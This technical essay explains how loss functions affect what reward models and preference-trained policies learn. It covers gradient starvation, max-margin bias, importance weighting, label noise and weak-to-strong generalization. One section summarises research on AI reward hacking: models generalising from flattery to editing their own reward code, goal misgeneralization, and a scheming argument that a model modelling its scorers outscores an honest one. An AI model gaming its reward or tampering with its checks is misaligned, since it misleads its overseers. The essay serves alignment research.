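Suppose an untrained reward model sees ten comparisons. The preferred answer is longer in all ten, and in one of them it is also the only correct answer. The model scores an answer by adding one weight if it is the longer answer and another if it is correct, and both weights start at zero. Each comparison initially pushes the length weight up with a gradient of magnitude 0.5, and one of them also pushes the correctness weight up equally strongly.

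When the weight on length reaches 4.6, the model predicts the preferred answer with at least 99% confidence in every comparison. The push on the one comparison from which the model could learn correctness has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.01. Length has always received at least ten times as much push as correctness, so the weight on correctness is at most 0.46. If two answers are equally long and only one is correct, the model prefers the correct one with a probability of at most 61%. A policy trained on this reward model would gain at least ten times as much reward from lengthening an answer as from correcting it.

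Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and proved the same bound for a small neural network. In their setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction of them. Neither appears in the other class, so the presence of either identifies the class. If the rarer feature appears in 10% of the examples and training continues until the network is 99.99% confident on the common feature, its confidence on the rarer feature alone is at most 72%. At 1% of the examples, the limit is 52%, barely better than chance. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary separates the classes and that each neuron initially responds to only one class.

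They also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs, after making every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker. The network correctly classified all the test pictures changed in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unchanged ones. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and muzzles, but the network had learned to rely on brightness.

The experiment used only cross-entropy, so it doesn't show that this loss was responsible. In the example with ten comparisons, another loss would not have helped. A weight on length alone can give every preferred answer a lead of exactly 1 point, which minimises squared error on the raw score with no weight on correctness. As long as length always predicts the preferred answer in the training data, nothing in the loss favours learning anything else. The loss matters more when the easy feature is wrong for some examples or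 fits the examples unevenly.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied how learning one feature can suppress another when a network is trained on cross-entropy with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. They considered networks so wide that the output is almost linear in the parameters, and split what the network can learn from the data into separate features, each with its own strength. They say one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training.

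In their argument, the parameters at the minimum are a weighted sum of the training examples, and each example's weight is how strongly its loss still pushes the model's output. If the strong feature already explains an example that contains both features, that push is weaker, so the example adds less to the sum and the model learns less of the weak feature. For two features that overlap slightly, they prove that strengthening the stronger one always weakens the response to the other.

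A thought experiment from earlier work illustrates the problem. A chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow, and a network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow arrows. Following arrows is harmless in itself, but once the network can do it, its loss is close to zero and almost no gradient is left to teach it chess.

Starvation can also help when new data resemble the training data, because the strong features still work and a network that never learned the weak ones has had less opportunity to fit noise. Both groups of researchers suggest that this may partly explain why large networks generalise well. A reward model loses this benefit once the policy's answers stop resembling the comparisons it was trained on.

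### Penalising large scores

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit. With a penalty of cz²/2, where z is the logit, the push on a correctly labelled positive example becomes (1 − p) − cz. If c = 0.01, the push is zero at a logit of about 3.4, a probability of 97%. Training raises the score below that point and lowers it above. Cross-entropy then has a finite target for every example, much as squared error on the raw score does. In their equations, the features no longer interact, and each example's push changes independently of the others.

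Their main test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but for only 10% of the test data. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only the shape of the digit could reach at most 75% accuracy.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
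|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy with spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Two rival methods reached 67.1% and 68.7%, but they need to know which of the two halves each training image comes from.

Pezeshki and colleagues then removed the digits and left only the colours. The networks trained with spectral decoupling and with plain cross-entropy each classified 9.4% of these blank images correctly, so both had learned to use colour. However, plain cross-entropy had produced complete confidence in predictions based on colour, whereas spectral decoupling had kept confidence low enough for the shape of the digit to change the prediction.

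This result depends on how the researchers chose the size of the penalty. They tuned every method on the test images, as is usual for this data set. The training data gave no reason to trust shape over colour. Colour predicted the training labels about 85% of the time and shape at most 75%, so the best possible predictor on those data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. The researchers warn that the scores show only how much control the penalty gives over what a network learns.

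They had a similar result on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the network had to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network trained with plain cross-entropy had an average test accuracy of 94.6%, but only 40.4% in the worst group. With the penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.6% and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%. For this task they used a version of the penalty with four settings, tuned separately for each hair colour. A method that uses group labels during training reached 87.8% in the worst group.

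On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on images with slight changes computed to fool the network. Accuracy on the original images stayed at about 93%.

### Why cross-entropy scores keep growing

Without a penalty, raising the score of the correct class always lowers cross-entropy. Data are separable if some setting of the model classifies every training example correctly. Doubling all the scores of such a model lowers its loss, and doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite setting is a minimum. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows where gradient descent goes instead.

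"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" (Soudry et al., 2018) analyses a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The classifier's decisions depend on the direction of the weights, not their size. The paper proves that the size grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, while the direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples.

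Suppose that at some point in training one example has a score of 1 on the correct side of the boundary and another has a score of 2. For large scores, cross-entropy's push on an example is about e to the power of minus the score. If the weights grow tenfold, the scores become 10 and 20, and the push on the example nearer the boundary is about 22,000 times the push on the other. The nearest examples soon supply almost all the gradient, and the boundary turns until it is as far from them as possible. If the steps are small enough, the starting point and step size don't affect the final direction.

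Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the training loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction has shrunk only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the remaining distance. A network can therefore keep changing long after its training loss has become negligible, as Soudry and colleagues saw when they trained a convolutional image classifier on CIFAR-10.

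| | After 50 passes through the data | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |

As training continued, the network misclassified fewer of the validation images, which it had not trained on. Its loss on them more than doubled, however, because it became more confident about the ones it still got wrong. Soudry and colleagues advise using the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

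That advice suits a classifier, but a reward model's scores matter as well as its rankings. With unlimited data, a model minimises cross-entropy by predicting the true probabilities, but on a finite training set that it can fit perfectly, it lowers the loss by moving towards complete certainty. The logistic loss on comparisons behaves the same way, so a large enough reward model trained for long enough would widen the gaps between its scores without limit.

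The optimiser also matters. Soudry and colleagues found that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, didn't change the direction. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks that adjusts the step size for each parameter, reached a different boundary on a simple data set, though it also classified every training example correctly. Their theorem covers linear models and a few restricted kinds of deep network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, still presents the result for linear classifiers.

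### When the weights on examples stop mattering

A developer who cares more about some examples can multiply their loss by a weight. With unlimited data, this shifts the model's forecasts by a fixed amount, but on separable data the shift eventually makes almost no difference. Multiplying the push e^(−m) by a weight w gives the push of an unweighted example whose score m is lower by ln w. A weight of 256 therefore acts like lowering the score by 5.5 points, which is a lot when scores are around 5 and very little when they are in the hundreds. Giving an example a weight of 3 is also the same as including it three times, and copies don't change which boundary leaves the widest gap.

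Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes' losses at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number bore no clear relation to the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. For networks that differed only in their random starting point, the figure was 78%.

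The effect also appeared when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the influence of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Flipping 5% of the labels in the cat and dog data did not change the result, because the network could still memorise every example.

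Penalising the size of the parameters restored some of the importance weights' influence, since the penalty keeps the scores from growing. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and doesn't limit the scores, restored none. Removing examples from one class changed the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on artificial data and CIFAR-10, reached the same conclusion. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that for linear models on separable data, the weights affect how fast training converges.

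Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the failure of importance weighting to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They replaced it with a tail that falls like a power of the score m, such as 1/m. The gradient then has size 1/m², so an example with a weight of 4 has the same push as an unweighted example with half its score, however large the scores become. They proved that a linear classifier trained with such a loss ends in a direction that depends on the weights. This is consistent with Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), who showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent reaches the maximum margin for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power, but not for losses with heavier tails.

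Wang and colleagues also compared the two tails on a problem where one class is much rarer in training than in testing. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight, however the examples are weighted. With a 1/m tail and a large enough weight on the rare class, the error goes to zero as the data grow. The weight has to be about the cube of the imbalance, so a class that is ten times rarer needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of the standard 10.

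Networks were kept training after they reached 100% training accuracy on two data sets, one with ten cats for every dog and the other a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had only 33 images. Weighting barely helped cross-entropy. The new loss with the same weights did significantly better on both data sets, and larger weights improved it further. Its largest gain over weighted cross-entropy was 9% in test accuracy. Stopping early helped both losses and closed much of the gap between them. One specialised loss beat the new loss by 2% on cats and dogs, after more extensive tuning.

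This effect may be mostly absent in reward models, because developers usually train them for only a few passes over the data. But if a developer gives safety comparisons five times the weight of the others, their influence also depends on when training stops and how strongly a penalty holds the scores down. None of these experiments trained a reward model, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

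### Does squared error make a worse classifier?

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, with five random starting points for each. Squared error was at least as accurate as cross-entropy on 22 tasks, even though earlier work had tuned the other settings for cross-entropy. Its results also varied less between starting points on 21 tasks.

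| Task | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases, BERT (accuracy) | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Predicting text, Transformer-XL on enwik8 (accuracy) | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Transcribing speech, Librispeech, recurrent network (word error rate) | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Classifying images, ImageNet, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| Classifying images, ImageNet, EfficientNet (accuracy) | 74.6% | 77.0% |

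Hui and Belkin fitted the raw scores and removed the softmax function, which seemed to hinder training, as the slopes above would suggest. For tasks with many classes, they also had to raise the target for the correct class from 1 to 30 and multiply its error by 15. With 1,000 classes, all but one of the targets are 0, so an output of zero for every class is already close to the target on average.

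This adjustment leaves some doubt about language models, because the language-modelling tasks had at most 204 possible outputs, whereas a modern language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more. The accuracy figures are also weak evidence about starvation, because the test data came from the same source as the training data, so a network that relied on an easy feature would lose no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalty proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues barely changed ordinary accuracy but more than doubled accuracy on altered images. Two losses can therefore score similarly on the usual test but produce reward models with different weaknesses that a policy could exploit.

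### Is the loss a goal or a source of updates?

People often describe a trained system as trying to minimise its loss or maximise its reward, but alignment researchers disagree about whether this is useful. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates the objective that training optimises from any objective the trained system pursues. It focuses on trained systems that themselves search for good plans, which it calls mesa-optimisers. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for clean floors might learn to collect as much dust as possible. The two objectives favour the same behaviour while the only dust is on the floor, but different behaviour when the robot finds a plant pot full of soil.

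Alex Turner went further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that one shouldn't expect a trained agent to value its reward at all. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the reward only sets the size and sign of the parameter update after each answer. On Turner's account, it strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and these may have nothing to do with reward. A policy that has never tampered with its reward gets no update towards doing so.

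An experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supports part of this. They trained an agent in a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had learned to run to the end of the level, even though training rewarded it only for reaching the coin.

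One reply to Turner is that training still selects for reward. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) argued that whenever scorers make mistakes, a capable model that works out how people score it and acts on that will outscore a model that is simply honest. If the model sometimes reasons this way, the higher reward makes such reasoning more common, which is the kind of strengthening Turner describes. Turner's argument also doesn't apply to systems that plan by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward, since those use reward as a target by design.

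There is some evidence that models can generalise from exploiting simple loopholes to tampering with their reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks with loopholes, starting with flattery of the user's political views. They then tested the models on a new task in which the models could edit the code that computed their reward. Without any training on that task, the models edited the code in fewer than 1% of trials.

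The work on feature learning addresses only part of this dispute. The cat and dog experiment supports Turner's emphasis on updates, because one network could reach almost zero training loss by using brightness and another by recognising animals, and the loss alone doesn't determine which one training produces. The maximum-margin theorem partly counters this. For linear models, the loss and the optimiser together determine the direction that training converges to, whatever the starting point. But convergence is so slow that the order in which a network learns its features matters more if training stops after a few passes.

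None of these classifiers makes plans, so they can't show whether a capable policy would come to represent its reward and pursue it. The answer affects which errors in a reward model a policy will exploit. A policy that has only learned habits will exploit errors it came across during training, such as high scores for long answers. One that works out what the reward model scores highly could also find errors that no earlier answer had revealed.

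## Which labelling errors a loss makes a model copy

Some of the errors that a policy can exploit enter a reward model through its labels. The model is trained to agree with its labellers, so the labels are themselves a proxy objective, and the model lowers its loss by copying the labellers' mistakes. How many it copies depends on the loss and on whether the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn.

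### The pull of a wrong label

Cross-entropy's slope is p − y, so it pushes hardest where the model confidently disagrees with the label, even if the model is right and the label is wrong. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) gives the absolute error of a softmax classifier as 2 − 2u, where u is the probability the classifier gives the labelled class. The slope with respect to that class's logit is −2u(1 − u), which is small when u is near 0 as well as when it is near 1, so absolute error pushes only weakly where the model confidently disagrees with the label.

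| Probability given to the label | Push under cross-entropy | Push under absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose a model gives 99% probability to the correct one of two classes on each of 100 examples, and five of the labels are wrong. Those five examples contribute 84% of the total gradient magnitude on the model's scores under cross-entropy, but only 5% under absolute error.

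However, absolute error also gives little weight to correct labels on cases the model gets badly wrong. Ghosh and colleagues warn that training with it is slow because the gradient quickly becomes tiny. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reports that when a model learns too little from a noise-robust loss, researchers often combine that loss with cross-entropy to get some of the benefits of each.

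### When the mistakes are random

Ghosh and colleagues call a loss symmetric if its values for all the possible labels of an example add up to the same total whatever the classifier predicts. With k classes, absolute error always adds up to 2k − 2. The total for cross-entropy varies with the prediction.

Now suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and every wrong class is equally likely to replace the right one. If L is the loss on the correct label and C the constant, the losses on the other labels add up to C − L. The expected loss on the noisy label is then

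(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(k − 1) = constant + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))L

With ten classes and 60% of the labels wrong, the multiplier on L is one third. Random mistakes shrink the differences in loss between models, but they don't change which model is best as long as η, the fraction of wrong labels, is below (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of classes. For ten classes, that limit is 90%.

A sufficiently flexible model trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would also pick the right class here, predicting 40% for the correct class and about 7% for each of the others. But with a finite sample, a network can memorise individual wrong labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2017 finding that deep networks easily fit completely random labels on two standard image collections.

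Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on six data sets with deliberately corrupted labels and tested them on data with clean labels. The table gives accuracy for three of the six.

| Data set | Loss | No wrong labels | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| | Absolute error | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
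| | Absolute error | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |
| RCV1 (news stories) | Cross-entropy | 91.3% | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| | Absolute error | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.4% |

On RCV1, absolute error lowered accuracy by four points when every label was correct. Squared error is bounded but not symmetric, and Ghosh and colleagues place its robustness between that of absolute error and cross-entropy. The results on digits and photographs fit that ranking. On a small set of newswire stories with 60% of the labels wrong, however, accuracy was 41% with squared error and 47% with cross-entropy.

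### Random noise and convex boosters

A well-known theorem about boosting seems to show that random labelling mistakes can ruin any convex loss. Boosting algorithms combine many crude classifiers into an accurate one by weighted vote. Many of them choose the weights by minimising a convex potential, a smooth convex function of the correct label's lead in the vote. The function falls towards zero as the lead grows. Examples include the logistic loss and the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, a popular booster.

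Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that for any convex potential and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 50%, they can construct four examples that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, but two of which are misclassified by the vote that minimises the loss on the noisy labels. Each example has two features and a positive label. With one parameter of the construction set to 0.05, the examples are as follows.

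| Example | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | 0 |
| Penalizer (appears twice) | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Puller | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A positive weight on the first feature alone classifies all four examples correctly. Suppose 10% of the labels flip at random, so the ideal forecast for every example is 90%, a score of 2.2. Reaching that score on the penalizers with the first feature alone takes a weight of about 44. The large-margin example then also has a score of about 44, and each flipped copy of it has a logistic loss of about 44. The total loss is instead lowest with a weight of about 2.9 on the first feature and about 3.5 on the second. These weights give the puller a clearly positive score, but both penalizers score −0.03 and are misclassified.

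Stopping early doesn't help, and neither does capping the total size of the model's weights in advance. Long and Servedio ran three boosters on 100 artificial data sets with 21 yes-or-no features and 10% label noise. A simple majority vote of the features classifies every uncorrupted example correctly, but the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports that, on data of this kind, LogitBoost gave large weights to the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers, and a small weight to each penalizer.

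The theorem has a limited scope. Long and Servedio choose the four examples after fixing the noise rate, and they leave open whether boosters can tolerate noise that is low enough for a given margin. The theorem also does not cover non-convex potentials, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which one such booster, BrownBoost, tolerated the noise.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) traces the failure to the weighted vote, which ties the four scores together so that one cannot reach 2.2 without another reaching 44. Mansour and colleagues kept the convex losses but let the booster build other models, such as decision trees, which can treat each example separately. On the same data, these models learned the best possible forecast at any noise level. A neural network is also far more flexible than a weighted vote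 of two features, so the theorem doesn't show that cross-entropy will ruin a reward model. The danger with a network is instead that it is flexible enough to memorise the flipped labels.

The unhinged loss 1 − m, where m is the score in favour of the label, is convex and tolerates random noise. The theorem does not cover this loss because its value keeps decreasing below zero. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* proves that its multi-class form is the only convex symmetric loss among losses that treat all classes alike and meet some basic conditions.

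The unhinged loss tolerates label noise, but it can still produce a poor classifier. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, give separable data on which the classifier that minimises this loss gets half the cases wrong even without noise. The slope is the same for every example, so raising a score that is already high lowers the loss as much as correcting a mistake. When the length of the weight vector is capped, the best weights point towards the average of the examples. Noise doesn't change that direction, which is why the loss is robust, but the direction may be wrong to begin with. Long and Servedio add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

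### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Labellers make more mistakes on some examples than on others, and Ghosh and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for this case. If there are two classes and no example's error rate exceeds 40%, a model that minimises a symmetric loss on the noisy labels has a loss on clean labels at most five times the lowest possible. This factor grows without limit as the highest error rate approaches 50%.

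That limit gives a workable definition of a systematic error as one the labeller makes more often than not on some kind of example. With either cross-entropy or absolute error, a flexible model that fits the labels will learn the wrong label there because it is the more common one. The average error rate doesn't reveal the problem. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the right label is still the more common one for every kind of example, but a labeller who is always wrong on the same 30% of cases teaches the model a false rule for those cases.

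Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a model copies systematic labelling errors more than random ones. They took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained a labeller on only some of them. A student model with access to all the features could copy the labeller exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the labeller. They then trained a student on correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the labeller's error rate, and this student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labeller's output, the student recovered roughly the labeller's original accuracy, because it averaged out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

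They also corrupted the labels of the longest examples in several language tasks, matching a small model's overall error rate. Length is easy for a network to detect, and students learned these mistakes much faster than the small model's natural ones.

Random mistakes also harm a reward model somewhat, by shrinking the differences between its scores. If 10% of choices flip at random, the model should never predict a choice with more than 90% probability. A pair of answers whose true scores differ by 3 points then appears to differ by 1.8, and a pair that differs by 6 points appears to differ by only 2.2.

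### Strong students with weak supervisors

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from a less capable labeller, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small supervisor model on correct labels and used its predictions as weak labels to train a larger student model. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap.

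All the models came from the GPT-4 family. The results below are for plain fine-tuning on the weak labels.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Falls |
| Predicting preferences for ChatGPT's reward model | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

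Students nearly always beat their supervisors, even though the loss rewarded them for imitation. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student fitted to the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and do no better. The gain therefore depends on stopping training well before the loss reaches its minimum. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the data once. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying some of the mistakes, though larger students copied fewer.

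Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss to reduce the copying. The target becomes a mixture of the weak label and the student's own prediction after that prediction is rounded to 0 or 1.

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded prediction

Suppose the weak label is 20% and the student forecasts 90%. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient pushing the student's logit down is 0.7. If the loss instead gives a weight α of 0.75 to the student's own forecast, rounded to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The gradient falls to 0.1, so the student's forecast can stay well above the label. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's forecasts in each batch became 1, which works only for tasks with a few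 classes in known proportions.

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and it sometimes lowered accuracy when the supervisor and student were close in size. It also reinforces the student's existing predictions, whether or not they are right.

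Burns and colleagues also tried a noise-robust version of cross-entropy, which didn't help. This would be expected if a small model's mistakes are systematic, since such losses protect against random mistakes. Stronger weight decay and dropout didn't help significantly either. Discarding the labels the supervisor was least confident about helped only when the labels were very inaccurate.

Other remedies worked on particular tasks. On chess, a chain of students of increasing size did better than a single large jump in size. On the preference task, first training the student to generate the answers in the data, ignoring which ones people preferred, recovered another 10 to 20 points of the gap. The researchers did not train a policy against any of the resulting reward models.

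They expect the results to overstate how well the method works in one respect. Their students had no special skill at imitating a smaller model, whereas future models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human labeller would say.

### What misfit guarantees

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar et al., 2024) explains how a student can be more accurate than the weak labels it is trained on, even when it minimises the loss. The theorem concerns squared error and the student's misfit, which is the average squared difference between its predictions and those labels.

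student's true error ≤ weak labels' true error − misfit

Suppose the true value is 1 in two cases and the weak labels are 0 and 1.6. The student's features don't distinguish the cases, so it must predict the same number for both, and minimising squared error makes that number the average of the labels, 0.8. The weak labels' mean squared error is 0.68 and the student's is 0.04. The misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels, is 0.64. The student couldn't represent the difference between the two labelling errors, so it copied only their average, -0.2.

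The proof assumes that the set of functions the student can represent is convex, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in the set. It also assumes that the student learns the function in this set closest to the weak labels. In the simplest version, the set contains the truth. The student's function, the weak labels and the truth then form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. A second version covers students that can't represent the truth exactly and learn from a finite sample.

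The result is attractive because a developer can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers. But misfit is evidence of a gain only if the assumptions hold, since a student too simple for the task also disagrees with its labels.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to every loss in the Bregman family, including KL divergence, so it applies to classification. The theorem assumes a convex set of models, which neural networks rarely form, so the paper also analyses students that average the predictions of k models. For these students, the guarantee has an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

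When labels are probabilities, the direction of the KL divergence matters. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL, which averages the log ratio of label to student using the weak label's probabilities. The reverse KL averages the log ratio of student to label using the student's probabilities. Suppose the truth is 90% in two cases that the student can't tell apart, and the weak labels are 50% and 98%. The gains, measured as the fall in KL divergence from the truth, are as follows.

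| Training loss | Student's forecast | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 74% | 0.146 | 0.177 |
| Reverse KL | 87.5% | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The student's gain is at least as large as the misfit only for the reverse direction of the loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compared the two losses on GPT-2 models, using a harmlessness data set. Reverse cross-entropy consistently produced better students than standard cross-entropy, with or without a confidence term added to both. The confidence term itself helped only slightly. Absolute error has a similar advantage, and it is equivalent to reverse cross-entropy when each label is a single class rather than a set of probabilities.

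A loss with a better guarantee doesn't always produce a better student. If the first weak label in the example is 0.1% instead of 50%, the forward student forecasts 49% and the reverse student 18%. The reverse guarantee still holds because the weak labels are now very inaccurate, but the forward student is much closer to the truth.

### Guarantees under systematic mistakes

The misfit theorem still holds when the labelling mistakes are systematic, but it guarantees no improvement on them. If both weak labels in the first example are 0.2, the student predicts 0.2 for both cases, so the misfit is zero and the student's error equals that of the labels. Annotators' preference for long answers is a mistake of this kind, because a large network can represent length. Given enough data and training, the network would reproduce the bias with almost no misfit.

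Two papers reach similar conclusions in more formal settings. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that training on biased weak labels does not converge to the truth, however much data there is. Mixing in other data with their own bias doesn't generally fix this. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but notes that it is impractical. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies labels from a teacher trained on data in which some groups are scarce, so that an irrelevant feature predicts the answer. For a simplified regression model, it derives when the student still outperforms the teacher, and it proposes a remedy for cases where the student doesn't.

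*Trust Functions* (2026) reports a persistent gap between weakly supervised students and those trained on correct labels. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise the student's learning when new cases differ from the training data. Its method learns which weak labels to trust, which moves the problem from choosing a loss to choosing data.

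## Convex losses for training directly on preferences

Direct preference training applies a loss on preference comparisons to the policy itself, with no separate reward model and no need to generate answers during training. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023 and is simpler and needs less compute than reinforcement learning. Policies trained this way still over-optimise, getting worse if training goes far enough, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

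### Replacing the reward with a probability ratio

The derivation starts from the usual two-stage procedure, which trains a policy π to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y by a factor that depends on the reward r(y), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

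π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when one subtracts the reward of the dispreferred answer l from the reward of the preferred answer w. The reward difference is therefore βρ, where

ρ = ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))

Tang and colleagues generalise this to any loss f that could fit a reward model to comparisons. They replace the reward difference with βρ and train the policy to minimise the average of f(βρ) over the data.

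Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 20% each, and training moves the preferred one to 40% and the other to 10%. Then ρ is ln 2 − ln ½, or 1.39. With β = 1, the policy acts as a reward model that scores the preferred answer 1.39 points higher, so under the Bradley–Terry model it predicts that raters choose that answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same prediction requires ρ = 13.9, which makes the preferred answer about a million times as likely as the other. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model.

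Tang and colleagues list six losses, three of which correspond to existing methods. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses squared error, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. The last three columns give the push on βρ, which is minus the slope of the loss.

| Loss | f(x), where x = βρ | Method | Push at 0 | Push at 2 | Push at 5 |
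|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^−x) | DPO | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Exponential | e^−x | – | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^x)² | – | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − x) | SLiC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − x)² | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (x − 1)² | IPO | 2 | −2 | −8 |

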